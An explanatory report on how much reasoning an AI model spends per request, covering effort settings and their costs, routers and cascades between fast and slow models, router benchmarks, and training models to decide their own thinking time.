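# Who should decide how much reasoning an AI system spends on a request

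## The decision and the parties who can make it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can answer a request at once or reason through it first. Reasoning takes longer and costs more, but on many problems it produces a better answer. Someone or something has to decide how much the model reasons for each request. That may be the person asking, a program that sorts requests, the model itself, the company that runs it, or an employer or software developer that gives the person access to it.

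### Reasoning before an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it produces each token by processing the user's request and everything it has written so far. A model asked for 347 × 86 with no room to work has to produce the first digit of the product straight away. If it first writes 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text. Each token also takes a roughly fixed amount of computing, so writing out more steps puts more computing into the problem. It also gives the model a chance to correct a wrong step before answering.

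Reasoning tokens, or thinking tokens, are the text a model generates to reason before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model uses them to break a request down and consider more than one approach, and a single response may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A fast model answers with little or no prior reasoning, while a deliberative model reasons at length first. The two are often the same model set to different effort levels, such as low, medium and high.

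More reasoning can make a model much more accurate. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, ten attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, an American school mathematics contest. It got 25.3% right with reasoning switched off, 75.7% at low effort, 85.3% at medium, 94.7% at high and 96.7% at extra high. About seven tenths of the gain came from switching reasoning on at low effort.

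Reasoning helps unusually well in contest mathematics, but its effect on other work is less even. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as colleagues in a simulated organisation, going from the lowest to the highest effort raised the pass rate by 26.3 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and by 13.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On *Bench the Weights* (2026), where agents repair faulty neural networks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon did worse at its top setting (25%) than at medium (37%). On the visual test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra high multiplied the cost of each item nearly a hundredfold and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. The paper's explanation is that the models fail to extract the right evidence from the image, and more reasoning does not supply it.

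Reasoning takes time, computing power and money. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives figures for a since-superseded OpenAI model at five effort levels on the same set of tests.

| Effort level | Score | Seconds until the answer begins | Minutes per task | Output tokens for all tests (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| Medium | 52 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
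| High | 55 | 36.7 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Extra high | 55 | 96.5 | 9.4 | 32.3 |
| Max | 57 | 200.4 | 19.2 | 54.3 |

Going from low to medium added nine points and about three seconds before the answer began. Going from medium to max added five points and made that wait more than thirty times as long. The last column is a fair proxy for computing, since the same processors produce both the reasoning and the answer. It rose about fivefold from top to bottom.

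Providers, the companies that run the models, charge developers for reasoning tokens as output tokens. In an example in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 1,024 tokens of reasoning would cost about 4 cents and 20,000 would cost 80 cents. A developer can cap total output tokens, but OpenAI warns that if reasoning uses up the cap, the developer may pay for it and receive no visible answer.

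Answering a single question usually costs more at higher effort. Agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools as they go, can be an exception, because a model that thinks too little may take more steps. Sun and colleagues found that on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up scored 17.5% for $38,166 at low effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at max.

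### Who can decide

The user can set the amount of reasoning manually. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider with the levels Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, and a separate Pro option for difficult tasks. The available levels depend on the user's subscription. The Plus plan includes Medium and High but not Extra High, while the Free and Go plans have a single extra option, called Think, for harder questions.

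A router, a component that reads a request and decides which model answers it, can choose instead. OpenAI made a router a central part of ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any stated wish, such as "think hard about this".

A single model can also decide for each request whether to reason and for how long, which is called adaptive thinking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that a Claude model working this way may answer a simple factual question directly and reason at length about a tricky bug in the same conversation. The effort level serves as soft guidance, and no level guarantees that the model will reason on a given request.

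The provider also shapes the decision, because it trains the router and the model and sets the default effort, which applies if the user changes nothing. Defaults vary by model. According to Anthropic's guide, most Claude models start at high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 start at medium. For *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent requests that left the effort unset. Responses from the GPT-5.6 models listed the effort as medium. Claude Fable 5's documented default was high, and the model did not accept an instruction to turn reasoning off.

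There is often another party between the provider and the user, such as a developer or an employer. A developer who builds a product on a provider's model sets the effort level and can add standing instructions, such as one Anthropic suggests that ends "When in doubt, respond directly." A customer using a shop's chat window sees neither the setting nor the instructions. At work, an administrator may control which models staff can use, as OpenAI notes for its Business and Enterprise plans.

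### Default, override and visibility

Three questions about any such arrangement are easy to confuse: who sets the default, who may override it, and who can see what the system chose. The answers can differ within one product. In ChatGPT's Business plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, the system can add reasoning automatically while the user has Instant selected. The Higher intelligence setting provides an override. But the extra reasoning may draw on the user's allowance while the selection still reads Instant, which will mislead a user who relies on that label. In most Enterprise and Edu workspaces, OpenAI has removed this automatic step, and members who want more reasoning have to select it from the options their workspace permits.

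An override may also run out or fail to work. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 at the medium setting. A user can ask Claude in a prompt to answer without deliberating, but Anthropic reports that this does not reliably reduce reasoning on Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

Developers can generally see more than users can. OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, though they show developers at most a summary of the reasoning and charge for all of it. Even when information is recorded, it can be hard to find, as happened with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, when a filter flagged a prompt meant for Claude Fable 5, the tool had an older model answer and noted the switch in a separate log event instead of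 in the answer. People testing the model had to search the logs to learn which one had replied. The switch was made for safety, not to save effort, but a user would have the same trouble with a switch made to save time.

Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for a service, like some car repairs, whose necessity the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Even with a full record, a user who gets a correct answer after a minute of reasoning cannot tell whether a three-second answer would also have been correct.

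### The decision as a formula

The trade-off can be put in one line. For a request x, choose the effort e that maximises

p(e, x) · V − w · t(e) − c(e)

Here p is the chance of a right answer, V is how much more a right answer is worth to the user than a wrong one, w is the value the user loses per minute of waiting, t is the waiting time in minutes and c is the monetary cost of the computing. If a wrong answer would do harm, V includes the harm avoided.

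Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use nearly the same expression, but as a total to minimize. They choose the model with the smallest sum of the money cost, the delay times a "price of latency", and a "price of error" for each wrong answer. If V is the price of error, both versions pick the same option. Their examples show how much the terms can vary. For a hospital that uses a model to write medical notes, they suppose that an error costs over $100 and a minute's delay about $1. For a search box in an online shop, an error might cost $1, while each extra tenth of a second drives customers away.

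In an illustrative case, a fast answer arrives after 3 seconds and is right 70% of the time, while a slow answer arrives after 60 seconds, is right 90% of the time and costs 3 cents more to compute. If the user's waiting costs 30 cents a minute, the extra 57 seconds cost 28.5 cents, which brings the total extra cost to 31.5 cents. The slow answer is 20 percentage points more likely to be right, so it is worth the extra cost when a right answer is worth more than about $1.58 (31.5 cents ÷ 0.2).

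Most of that cost is the user's waiting time. A user who loses nothing by waiting, because they spend the minute on something else, should choose the slow answer whenever V is above 15 cents. Sun and colleagues value waiting at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, or about 56 cents a minute, which raises the threshold to about $2.81. The threshold is even more sensitive to the gain in accuracy. If the slow answer were right 72% of the time instead of 90%, V would have to exceed $15.75.

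The formula includes the cost c regardless of who pays it. A developer who pays by the token pays c directly, but a ChatGPT subscriber pays a monthly fee, so the provider pays for an extra minute of reasoning.

### What each side knows

No single party knows all the terms. The provider knows c and can predict t. It can also estimate p by testing its models at every effort level and observing, across many conversations, which kinds of request the fast model gets wrong. This estimate is much better for a kind of request than for a particular one. When Sun and colleagues had models pick an effort level from the task description alone, the models did not consistently beat random allocation. Still, a user has far less evidence than the provider, because they have seen only a few answers and usually only one version of each.

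The user knows V and w, or at least knows them better than anyone else. Whether a minute's wait is a nuisance depends on what the person is doing, and people seldom mention that in the request. V is even harder to work out from outside. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis at about $333, based on the average malpractice payout, the share of lawsuits that follow a real error, and the frequency of lawsuits and of errors. This is a sensible way to price the doctor's legal exposure, but it leaves out the harm to the patient, who would surely give another figure.

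Two people can also send the same words with different stakes. Suppose one person asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a certain blood pressure drug because she is writing a quiz, and another asks because he has both tablets in his hand. Assume, again for illustration, that a right answer is worth 50 cents to her and $50 to him, and that the earlier figures hold for both. The slow answer leaves her 21.5 cents worse off than the fast one and him about $9.69 better off. A router that reads only the question must treat them alike. If quiz writers outnumber patients by more than 45 to one, sending everyone the fast answer gives the larger total benefit, but the man with the tablets gets an answer that is wrong three times in ten. He could add a sentence about his situation, which would put some information about V into x, but only if he realised it mattered.

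## How a router chooses between a fast and a slow model

A router picks a model before either has answered. It reads the request, and sometimes the earlier conversation, and estimates whether the slower or more expensive model would do enough better to be worth using. The main alternative is a cascade, in which the faster or cheaper model answers first and the system passes the request on if the answer looks poor.

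### From the request to the model

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source router that chose between GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, and Mixtral 8x7B, which cost about a hundredth as much. The same approach would work for choosing between a deliberative model and a fast one.

In the version that did best on open-ended questions, the router first converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. A small model, the win predictor, uses the embedding to estimate the probability that GPT-4's answer would beat Mixtral's. The router then compares that estimate with a threshold α between 0 and 1:

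call the strong model if P(strong wins | request) ≥ α, and the weak model otherwise

With α at 0.4, a request to shorten a paragraph might score 0.15 and go to Mixtral, while a request to find the flaw in a proof might score 0.7 and go to GPT-4. Only the chosen model runs. The most expensive router that Ong and colleagues tried added no more than 0.4% to the cost of using GPT-4.

Ong and colleagues trained the win predictor on past comparisons, starting with 80,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Any given pair of models had too few comparisons to be of much use, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers by overall rating. They then counted a win for a model in the top two tiers over one in the third tier as a win for "strong" over "weak". They fitted the predictor to maximize the probability it gave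 to the recorded votes. For some versions, they added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700.

*Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) describes a slightly older router that did not use human votes. Its training questions came from an existing collection of instructions, and an automatic measure of text quality determined which model's answer was better. The router predicts how difficult a request is and compares that with a quality level that the operator can change at any time. Ding and colleagues report up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality, though the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions.

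### Moving the threshold

The threshold α means little on its own, so an operator can start from a budget. To send 20% of traffic to the strong model, the operator runs the win predictor on, say, 1,000 recent requests, sorts the scores and sets α at the 200th highest. This works while the traffic stays similar. If harder requests come in during exam season, more will pass the threshold and the bill will rise. The operator can raise α to hold the share at 20%, but then some questions that would have gone to the strong model in a quiet month will go to the weak one.

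The results for MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another model marks out of ten, show the effect of the threshold. Ong and colleagues measured the shares below for their best router. The costs are based on their estimates of $24.70 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for Mixtral, assuming both write answers of the same length.

| Requests sent to GPT-4 | Performance gap recovered | Score | Cost per million tokens |
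|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | about 8.3 | $0.24 |
| 13.4% | 50% | 8.8 | $3.52 |
| 31.3% | 80% | about 9.1 | $7.90 |
| 100% | 100% | 9.3 | $24.70 |

The second column is a standard measure of a router's quality:

performance gap recovered = (router score − weak score) / (strong score − weak score)

In the second row, the measure is (8.8 − 8.3) / (9.3 − 8.3) = 0.5. A router that always calls the weak model scores 0 and one that always calls the strong model scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the share of strong calls. Here, sending the first 13% of requests to the strong model closed half the gap, while sending the last 69% closed only a fifth of it.

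Other ways of stating the same result can make a router look better than it is. Ong and colleagues also describe the score of 8.8 as 95% of GPT-4's quality, but Mixtral alone reaches about 89% on that scale. They report a 3.66-fold cost saving at that score compared with a router that picks at random, which needs GPT-4 for 49% of requests to close half the gap. Compared with calling GPT-4 every time, the router cuts the bill about sevenfold but loses half of GPT-4's advantage over Mixtral.

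The savings were also much smaller on other material, at 1.41 times on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 1.49 times on school mathematics problems. Even these savings required extra training data, because routers trained only on Arena votes did about as well as chance on both tests. Ong and colleagues attribute this to how little the test questions resembled those in the Arena. Adding about 1,500 exam questions, less than 2% of the training data, was enough to beat chance on MMLU. An operator therefore needs training examples of the kinds of requests its own router will handle.

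A single threshold also treats every user as having the same stakes. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the quiz writer should want the slow answer only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 63 percentage points, while the man with the tablets should want it for a gain of as little as 0.63 points. No value of α suits both. A win probability is not quite the same as a gain in accuracy, but the problem applies to both.

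### What the savings depend on

Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give a formula for the saving. If the strong model costs ρ times as much per request as the weak one, and a share φ of requests goes to it, then always calling the strong model costs

ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

times as much as routing. With a price ratio of 25 and 2% of requests going to the strong model, the saving is 16.9 times. This assumes that all requests are about the same length. If the hard 2% use a hundred times as many tokens as the others, the saving falls to 1.46 times. The correction matters a great deal for reasoning, because hard requests also tend to produce the most reasoning tokens.

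The saving also depends on whether the router can tell requests apart, which it may be unable to do even if its probabilities are accurate on average. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, a strong one that is right 99% of the time, and a router to which all requests look alike. If the router predicts a 90% chance of success for the cheap model on every request, its predictions are perfectly calibrated, meaning they match the observed frequencies, but it cannot identify which tenth will fail. To reach 98% accuracy overall, it must send 89% of requests to the strong model, and the saving shrinks to 1.12 times.

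### Checking a first answer

A cascade avoids part of this problem by checking one model's answer before deciding whether to use another. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested a cascade on financial headlines, where the task was to identify which way each headline suggested the gold price was moving. The cascade first sent each headline to GPT-J, a small and very cheap model. An even smaller model then used the headline and the answer to score the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade returned the answer. Otherwise, it sent the headline to J1-L, another inexpensive model, and returned that answer if it scored above 0.37. It used GPT-4 only when both answers failed these checks.

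Chen and colleagues trained the scoring model on headlines with known answers. An optimiser then picked the models, their order and the two thresholds to get the highest accuracy for a fifth of GPT-4's cost. The resulting cascade was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4. This was possible because on about 6% of headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model was right. The largest saving at equal accuracy was 98%. However, the tasks were narrow. A headline had four possible labels, and the scoring model had seen thousands of similar cases, so checking an answer was far easier than it would be for legal advice or an essay.

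Later cascades need less training. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to use large models, describes two of them. In AutoMix, the small model checks its own answer. Agreement-Based Cascading passes a request to the large model when several answers disagree. The paper criticizes cascades in general because each request passed on requires a complete second answer.

Leaving aside the cost of checking the fast model's answer, a cascade is cheaper than always using the slow model as long as the share of requests it passes to the slow model is below 1 − (fast cost ÷ slow cost). If a fast answer costs a twenty-fifth as much as a slow one, the cascade saves money until it passes on 96% of requests. If a fast answer costs half as much, the limit is 50%.

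Time is the harder constraint in a chat. If a fast answer takes 3 seconds and a slow one takes 60, a router delivers the slow answer after 60 seconds. A cascade runs the fast model first, so it delivers the slow answer after 63 seconds, plus the time for the check. The cascade must also hold back the fast answer until it has checked it, or show the user an answer that it may later replace. However, a router chooses using only the question, while a cascade can also use the fast answer. This lets the cascade catch a muddled answer to a question that looked easy, though a fluent wrong answer may pass the check.

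Newer systems combine the two designs. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) describes a 2025 method that treats routing and cascading as one problem. It also describes methods that choose the model and the number of attempts together, and others that train a model to signal its own confidence. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI said it planned to put fast answers and longer reasoning into a single model, which would remove the need for a separate router.

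### How routers perform now

Two comparisons put a router's accuracy in perspective. The first is the best single model, used for everything. The second is a perfect router, which knows every model's answer in advance and picks a correct one whenever there is one. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten routers under the same conditions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the averages for the part of the benchmark that used 20 small models of similar size:

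| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% |
| RouterDC, a learned router | 61.3% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each test set, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| Perfect router | 91.6% |

Avengers, one of the simplest routers, was also the best. It scored about four points above the best single model and about twenty points short of perfection. The router groups similar questions into clusters and uses whichever models did well on each cluster, with no neural network to train. It did slightly worse than a rule that picks one model per test set, which suggests that it had learned to recognise subjects such as mathematics or code but had learned little about individual questions.

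The other part of the benchmark used 13 large models with very different prices, which is closer to the choice between a fast and a slow model. The best routers either beat GPT-5, the best single model, by up to 4% or matched it for up to 31.7% less money. Several others did neither. Li and colleagues found that Hybrid LLM and FrugalGPT, which in this test chose only between a small and a large model, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from its own pool of models.

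*RouterArena*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions, each choosing from its own pool of models. Most routers called the best model in their pool too often, so they cost about as much as that model and did about as well. Two cut costs by roughly 35% while losing under 2% in accuracy. The ranking also lists GPT-5, but its score of 74.0% matches that of the single GPT-5 model on these questions, so it is weak evidence about the router in ChatGPT.

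To find out why routers stop improving, the same group later compared 21 methods on five benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The top five differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points, and the best results fell between 10.6 and 29.4 points short of a perfect router. One of the leading methods was a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them. Hybrid LLM's method came last on every benchmark.

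Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good overall. This is enough for easy questions, which many models get right, but the routers picked a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Good routers chose different models for up to 70% of requests and still scored nearly the same, because their gains and losses on those requests roughly cancelled out. Ten times more training data, a larger text encoder and further training together added only 1.24 points. They suggest showing the router part of an answer, which would make it more like a cascade.

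Newer models do not seem to have changed this. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The best single model got 29 questions wrong that another model got right. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task, such as coding or arithmetic, recovered 21 of them. The table Lee settled on answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. When Lee reran everything unchanged, 5.4% of the individual results differed, which is a reason to distrust a router's lead of only a point or two.

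The perfect router is a slightly unfair standard because its score includes lucky answers. Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. A router that chooses one of them in advance will be right 10% of the time. But if the models' successes are independent, at least one will be right 65% of the time, and the perfect router is scored as correct whenever that happens. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) puts this effect at 0.4, 3.5 and 5.1 points on three tests. When Lu and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it was right in most of ten attempts, 93% of the gap between real routers and the perfect one remained on one benchmark, so luck explains some of the gap but not most of it.

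Routers can also spend too much. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) gradually raised the budget on a benchmark with 11 models. Several routers eventually sent almost every request to GPT-4, though a perfect router that broke ties by price would have used it for fewer than 20%. On about 95% of the questions, models with different prices did equally well, and the routers' learned scores were usually higher for the more expensive one. Lai and colleagues reduced the waste by training a router to prefer the cheaper of two models that would do equally well.

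Most of these tests involve a choice among quite different models. When the choice is between a fast and a slow setting of one model, the slow setting is usually at least as accurate, so a router has little accuracy to gain over always reasoning, and its purpose is to save time and money. The savings of about a third in the better results above are a fair guide to what is possible, but they come from favourable cases. In the test by Sun and colleagues, which is closer to this choice, models that picked an effort level from the task description did not reliably beat random allocation.

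### The GPT-5 router

Of the four inputs that OpenAI named for the GPT-5 router, the type of conversation probably had a large influence on which model it chose, if Lee's result carries over. Complexity is the hardest to assess because it requires a judgement about the individual request. The need for tools is easier to detect, for instance when a question requires a web search. Only stated intent lets users say directly how much the answer matters to them. Once a user reached the usage limits, smaller "mini" versions replaced the two models.

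OpenAI also said that it trained the router continuously on when users switched models, how often people preferred a response, and measured correctness. These signals reward different things, but the announcement does not give their relative weights or explain how the cost of computing entered the decision.

A switch from the fast model to the deliberative one suggests that the fast answer was not good enough, and a switch the other way suggests that the wait was not worth it. Training on switches therefore rewards the router for choices that users don't override. But users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to switch either. The signal also comes mostly from people who know about the control and can use it. At launch, only paying users could select the deliberative model from a menu.

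Preference rates measure which answers people like. This is close to what the router should aim for when people can judge the result, as with a birthday speech. But when they cannot, they may prefer a clear and confident answer to a correct one, and the preference rate will then miss the benefit of the extra reasoning behind the correct answer.

Measuring correctness gives credit for right answers whether or not anyone likes them, but it requires something to check the answers against, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or a test that a program must pass. People asking about a rash or a tenancy agreement rarely supply anything that could be used to check the answer.

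A router that learns from its own traffic normally gets feedback only on the model it called. Suppose it estimates that the fast model answers 80% of tenancy law questions correctly and the deliberative model 82%, and it calls the deliberative model only for a gain of at least five points. If the deliberative model's real accuracy is 95%, the router will wrongly send all of these questions to the fast model. Because all the new data will then come from the fast model, it will keep confirming the 80% estimate but can't correct the 82% one.

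An overestimate of the deliberative model corrects itself. If the router's estimate is 95% and the true figure is 82%, the router will call the model, lower its estimate as results come in, and stop calling it. So the errors that last are underestimates of whichever model the router is not calling. This can also happen with the fast model, in which case users keep waiting for reasoning they do not need.

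OpenAI's three signals can break this loop in some cases. When a user switches models and asks again, OpenAI gets a result for both models. It also gets both if it measures preference by showing people two answers to the same request. When a question has an answer key, OpenAI can run both models on it. The loop is hardest to break when there is no key and the user cannot judge the answer, since few people will switch or complain.

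The usual remedy is to send a small random share of requests, perhaps 1%, to the model that the router would not have chosen. This costs some money and gives a few users a slower or worse answer. Someone still has to judge the results, and for the tenancy questions that would probably mean paying lawyers to grade a sample.

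## How a model sets its own thinking time

With adaptive thinking, the model that answers a request also decides how much to reason about it. In open models, where researchers can see how this works, the model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. It reasons until it writes the closing marker, and if it writes that marker straight away, it answers without reasoning. The model predicts these markers in the same way as any other token, so training can change how often it skips reasoning and how soon it stops.

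### Training a model to choose

In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with two small models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasoned at length about everything. The larger one spent over 2,600 tokens working out how far apart two cars driving at 60 and 70 miles an hour would be after two hours. When the researchers forced it to skip reasoning, it did about as well as it did with reasoning on the easiest three of the five levels in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

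They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. Each answer's score was:

score = correct + δ · skipped − reference accuracy

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, "skipped" is 1 if the model did not reason, and the reference accuracy is how often the original model got that question right. The bonus δ makes training favour skipping only where it lowers accuracy by less than δ. With δ at 0.05, a model should learn to skip reasoning on a question it gets right 93% of the time without reasoning and 96% with it, but should learn to reason if the figures are 60% and 90%. The model never skipped at first, so the researchers forced it to skip in half of its practice answers to give it examples to learn from.

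The smaller model's results show the effect of the bonus. The averages cover MATH500, AIME 2024 and GSM8K, a set of primary school problems.

| δ | Change in average accuracy (points) | Change in average length | AIME answers without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −32.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | +2.8 | −36.1% | 19.8% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 | −53.0% | 40.4% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −64.5% | 83.5% |

Accuracy rose most with no bonus, so the gain probably came from the extra practice in mathematics rather than from skipping reasoning. With the bonus, δ, at 0.05, the larger model's accuracy rose by 2.3 points and its answers became 40% shorter. It skipped reasoning on nearly all the primary school problems but on only 6% of the AIME problems.

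The bonus also assigns the same dollar value to every right answer. If a slow answer costs an extra 31.5 cents, as in the earlier example, setting δ to 0.05 means valuing each right answer at $6.30 (31.5 cents ÷ 0.05). A right answer is worth less than that to the woman writing the quiz, and far more to the man with the tablets.

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, used a different reward: 1 for a right short answer, slightly less for a right long answer, and −1 for any wrong answer. They had first taught a small model to begin short and long answers with different markers. With standard reinforcement learning, the model almost stopped reasoning within 120 training steps. The marker is a single token, and the standard method divides its influence by the length of the answer, so the marker for long answers got much weaker updates than the marker for short ones. Fang and colleagues solved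 this by giving the choice of marker its own fixed weight. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes the same collapse in a model that stopped reasoning on all questions, however complex, and also trains the choice separately from the answer.

The *Thinkless* model used 55% fewer tokens on MATH500, but its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.8%. On GSM8K it used about a third as many tokens and was slightly more accurate. It reasoned on every AIME problem and still used 61% fewer tokens, because training had also shortened its reasoning.

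Some newer methods control the length of reasoning more directly. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model, describes a penalty for answers that exceed a set length. The penalty is larger on problems the model already solves reliably, so the model has more room to explore hard ones. *When2Think* (2026) describes an efficiency bonus that the model gets only when its answer is right. If the model reasons, the bonus shrinks with every token, and shrinks faster on problems the original model usually solved.

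### How well models judge difficulty

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, trained only the token that determines whether the model reasons. This took about 2% of the computing they estimate for *AdaptThink*. The table gives their results for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and LG's Exaone4. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the accuracy each model would reach if it reasoned on the same share of questions, chosen at random.

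| Model and test | Share reasoned on | Accuracy if always reasoning | Accuracy with its own choice | Accuracy with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH500 | 31.8% | 91.1% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 93.8% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 25.0% | 96.6% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 56.4% | 74.4% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| Exaone4-1.2B, MATH500 | 25.5% | 91.0% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
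| Exaone4-1.2B, AIME 2024 | 21.9% | 54.0% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

The smaller Qwen model distinguished between the two tests, reasoning on about a third of the MATH500 problems and nearly all of the AIME problems. But within each test it did little better than chance at picking the problems that needed reasoning, much like the routers that recognised the type of task but learned little about individual questions. The larger Qwen model answered 44% of the AIME problems without reasoning and lost more than 21 points of accuracy. Exaone4 chose somewhat better than chance on both tests, but it reasoned slightly less often on AIME, the harder test. The figures for random choice are approximate because training may also have changed how well the models answered in each mode.

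A model can't set its thinking time from a question's difficulty alone, because reasoning may not help with a hard question. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared longer and shorter answers from Qwen3 models, using 64 answers to each question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model got right more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when an answer was about as long as the model's average correct answer, and lower when the answer was much shorter or longer.

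This comparison alone does not prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a model may write a long answer because it has already gone wrong. He and colleagues therefore also trained a model with a reward for shorter answers. On questions that the original model got right between a quarter and half of the time, shorter answers were often more accurate. They attribute this to the original model finding the right approach and then reasoning its way out of it. They also cite earlier studies in which models wrote too much on simple questions (overthinking) and abandoned promising approaches too early on hard ones (underthinking).

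Rewarding a model for short answers on every question, or for long ones, can backfire. One model rewarded for brevity wrote shorter answers at first, but then its wrong answers started getting longer. Models rewarded for length increasingly repeated themselves. An alternative is to set the reward separately for each question. The model writes 16 answers, and the reward favours the length of whichever half is more accurate, the eight shortest or the eight longest.

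On four mathematics tests, this method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 52.7% to 57.4% and cut its token use by 38%. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers cut token use by 30% and reached 54.8% accuracy, so most of the reduction in tokens did not depend on the new reward.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and mathematics problems, so it may understate how well the best current models judge difficulty. But Sun and colleagues found that newer models also have trouble judging difficulty when asked to pick an effort level in advance.

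### From token budgets to effort levels

Commercial models used to give developers more direct control. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Gemini 2.5 models accept a thinking budget, an upper limit on reasoning tokens. The maximum budget is 24,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the developer sets no budget, the model sets its own amount of reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens. Even a developer's budget is only a soft limit, and the actual number of tokens varies.

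A single budget is hard to choose for requests that the developer has not seen. A limit of 1,000 tokens may stop the model halfway through a proof, while a limit of 20,000 does nothing to prevent 2,600 tokens of reasoning about two cars. In November 2025, Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, announced a setting with named levels, which replaced the budget in Gemini 3. Anthropic has made the same change. Anthropic now describes token budgets as a legacy feature of some models and has developers choose an effort level:

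| Effort level | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| Low | Keeps reasoning to a minimum and skips it on simple tasks |
| Medium | Reasons moderately and may skip simple queries |
| High | Reasons on most requests that benefit from it, and deeply on complex tasks |
| Extra high | Reasons more readily and more deeply than at high |
| Max | Reasons most readily and most deeply, with no constraint on length |

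Anthropic calls its effort setting "soft guidance" because it influences how much the model reasons but does not fix a number of tokens. The system writes the effort level into the prompt, so it works more like an instruction than a limit. The hard limit is a cap on the total output of each call to the model. An agent that makes 30 calls gets a new cap each time, so the cap does not limit the cost of the whole task.

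Changing the effort level mid-conversation can be expensive because the level is part of the prompt. The system normally stores text it has already processed and reuses it at a lower price. In Anthropic's example, switching from medium to low effort made the system reprocess 3,546 stored tokens. A developer who lowers the effort for one easy message may therefore save nothing. On some models, Anthropic is testing a way to change the effort for a single message without losing the stored text.

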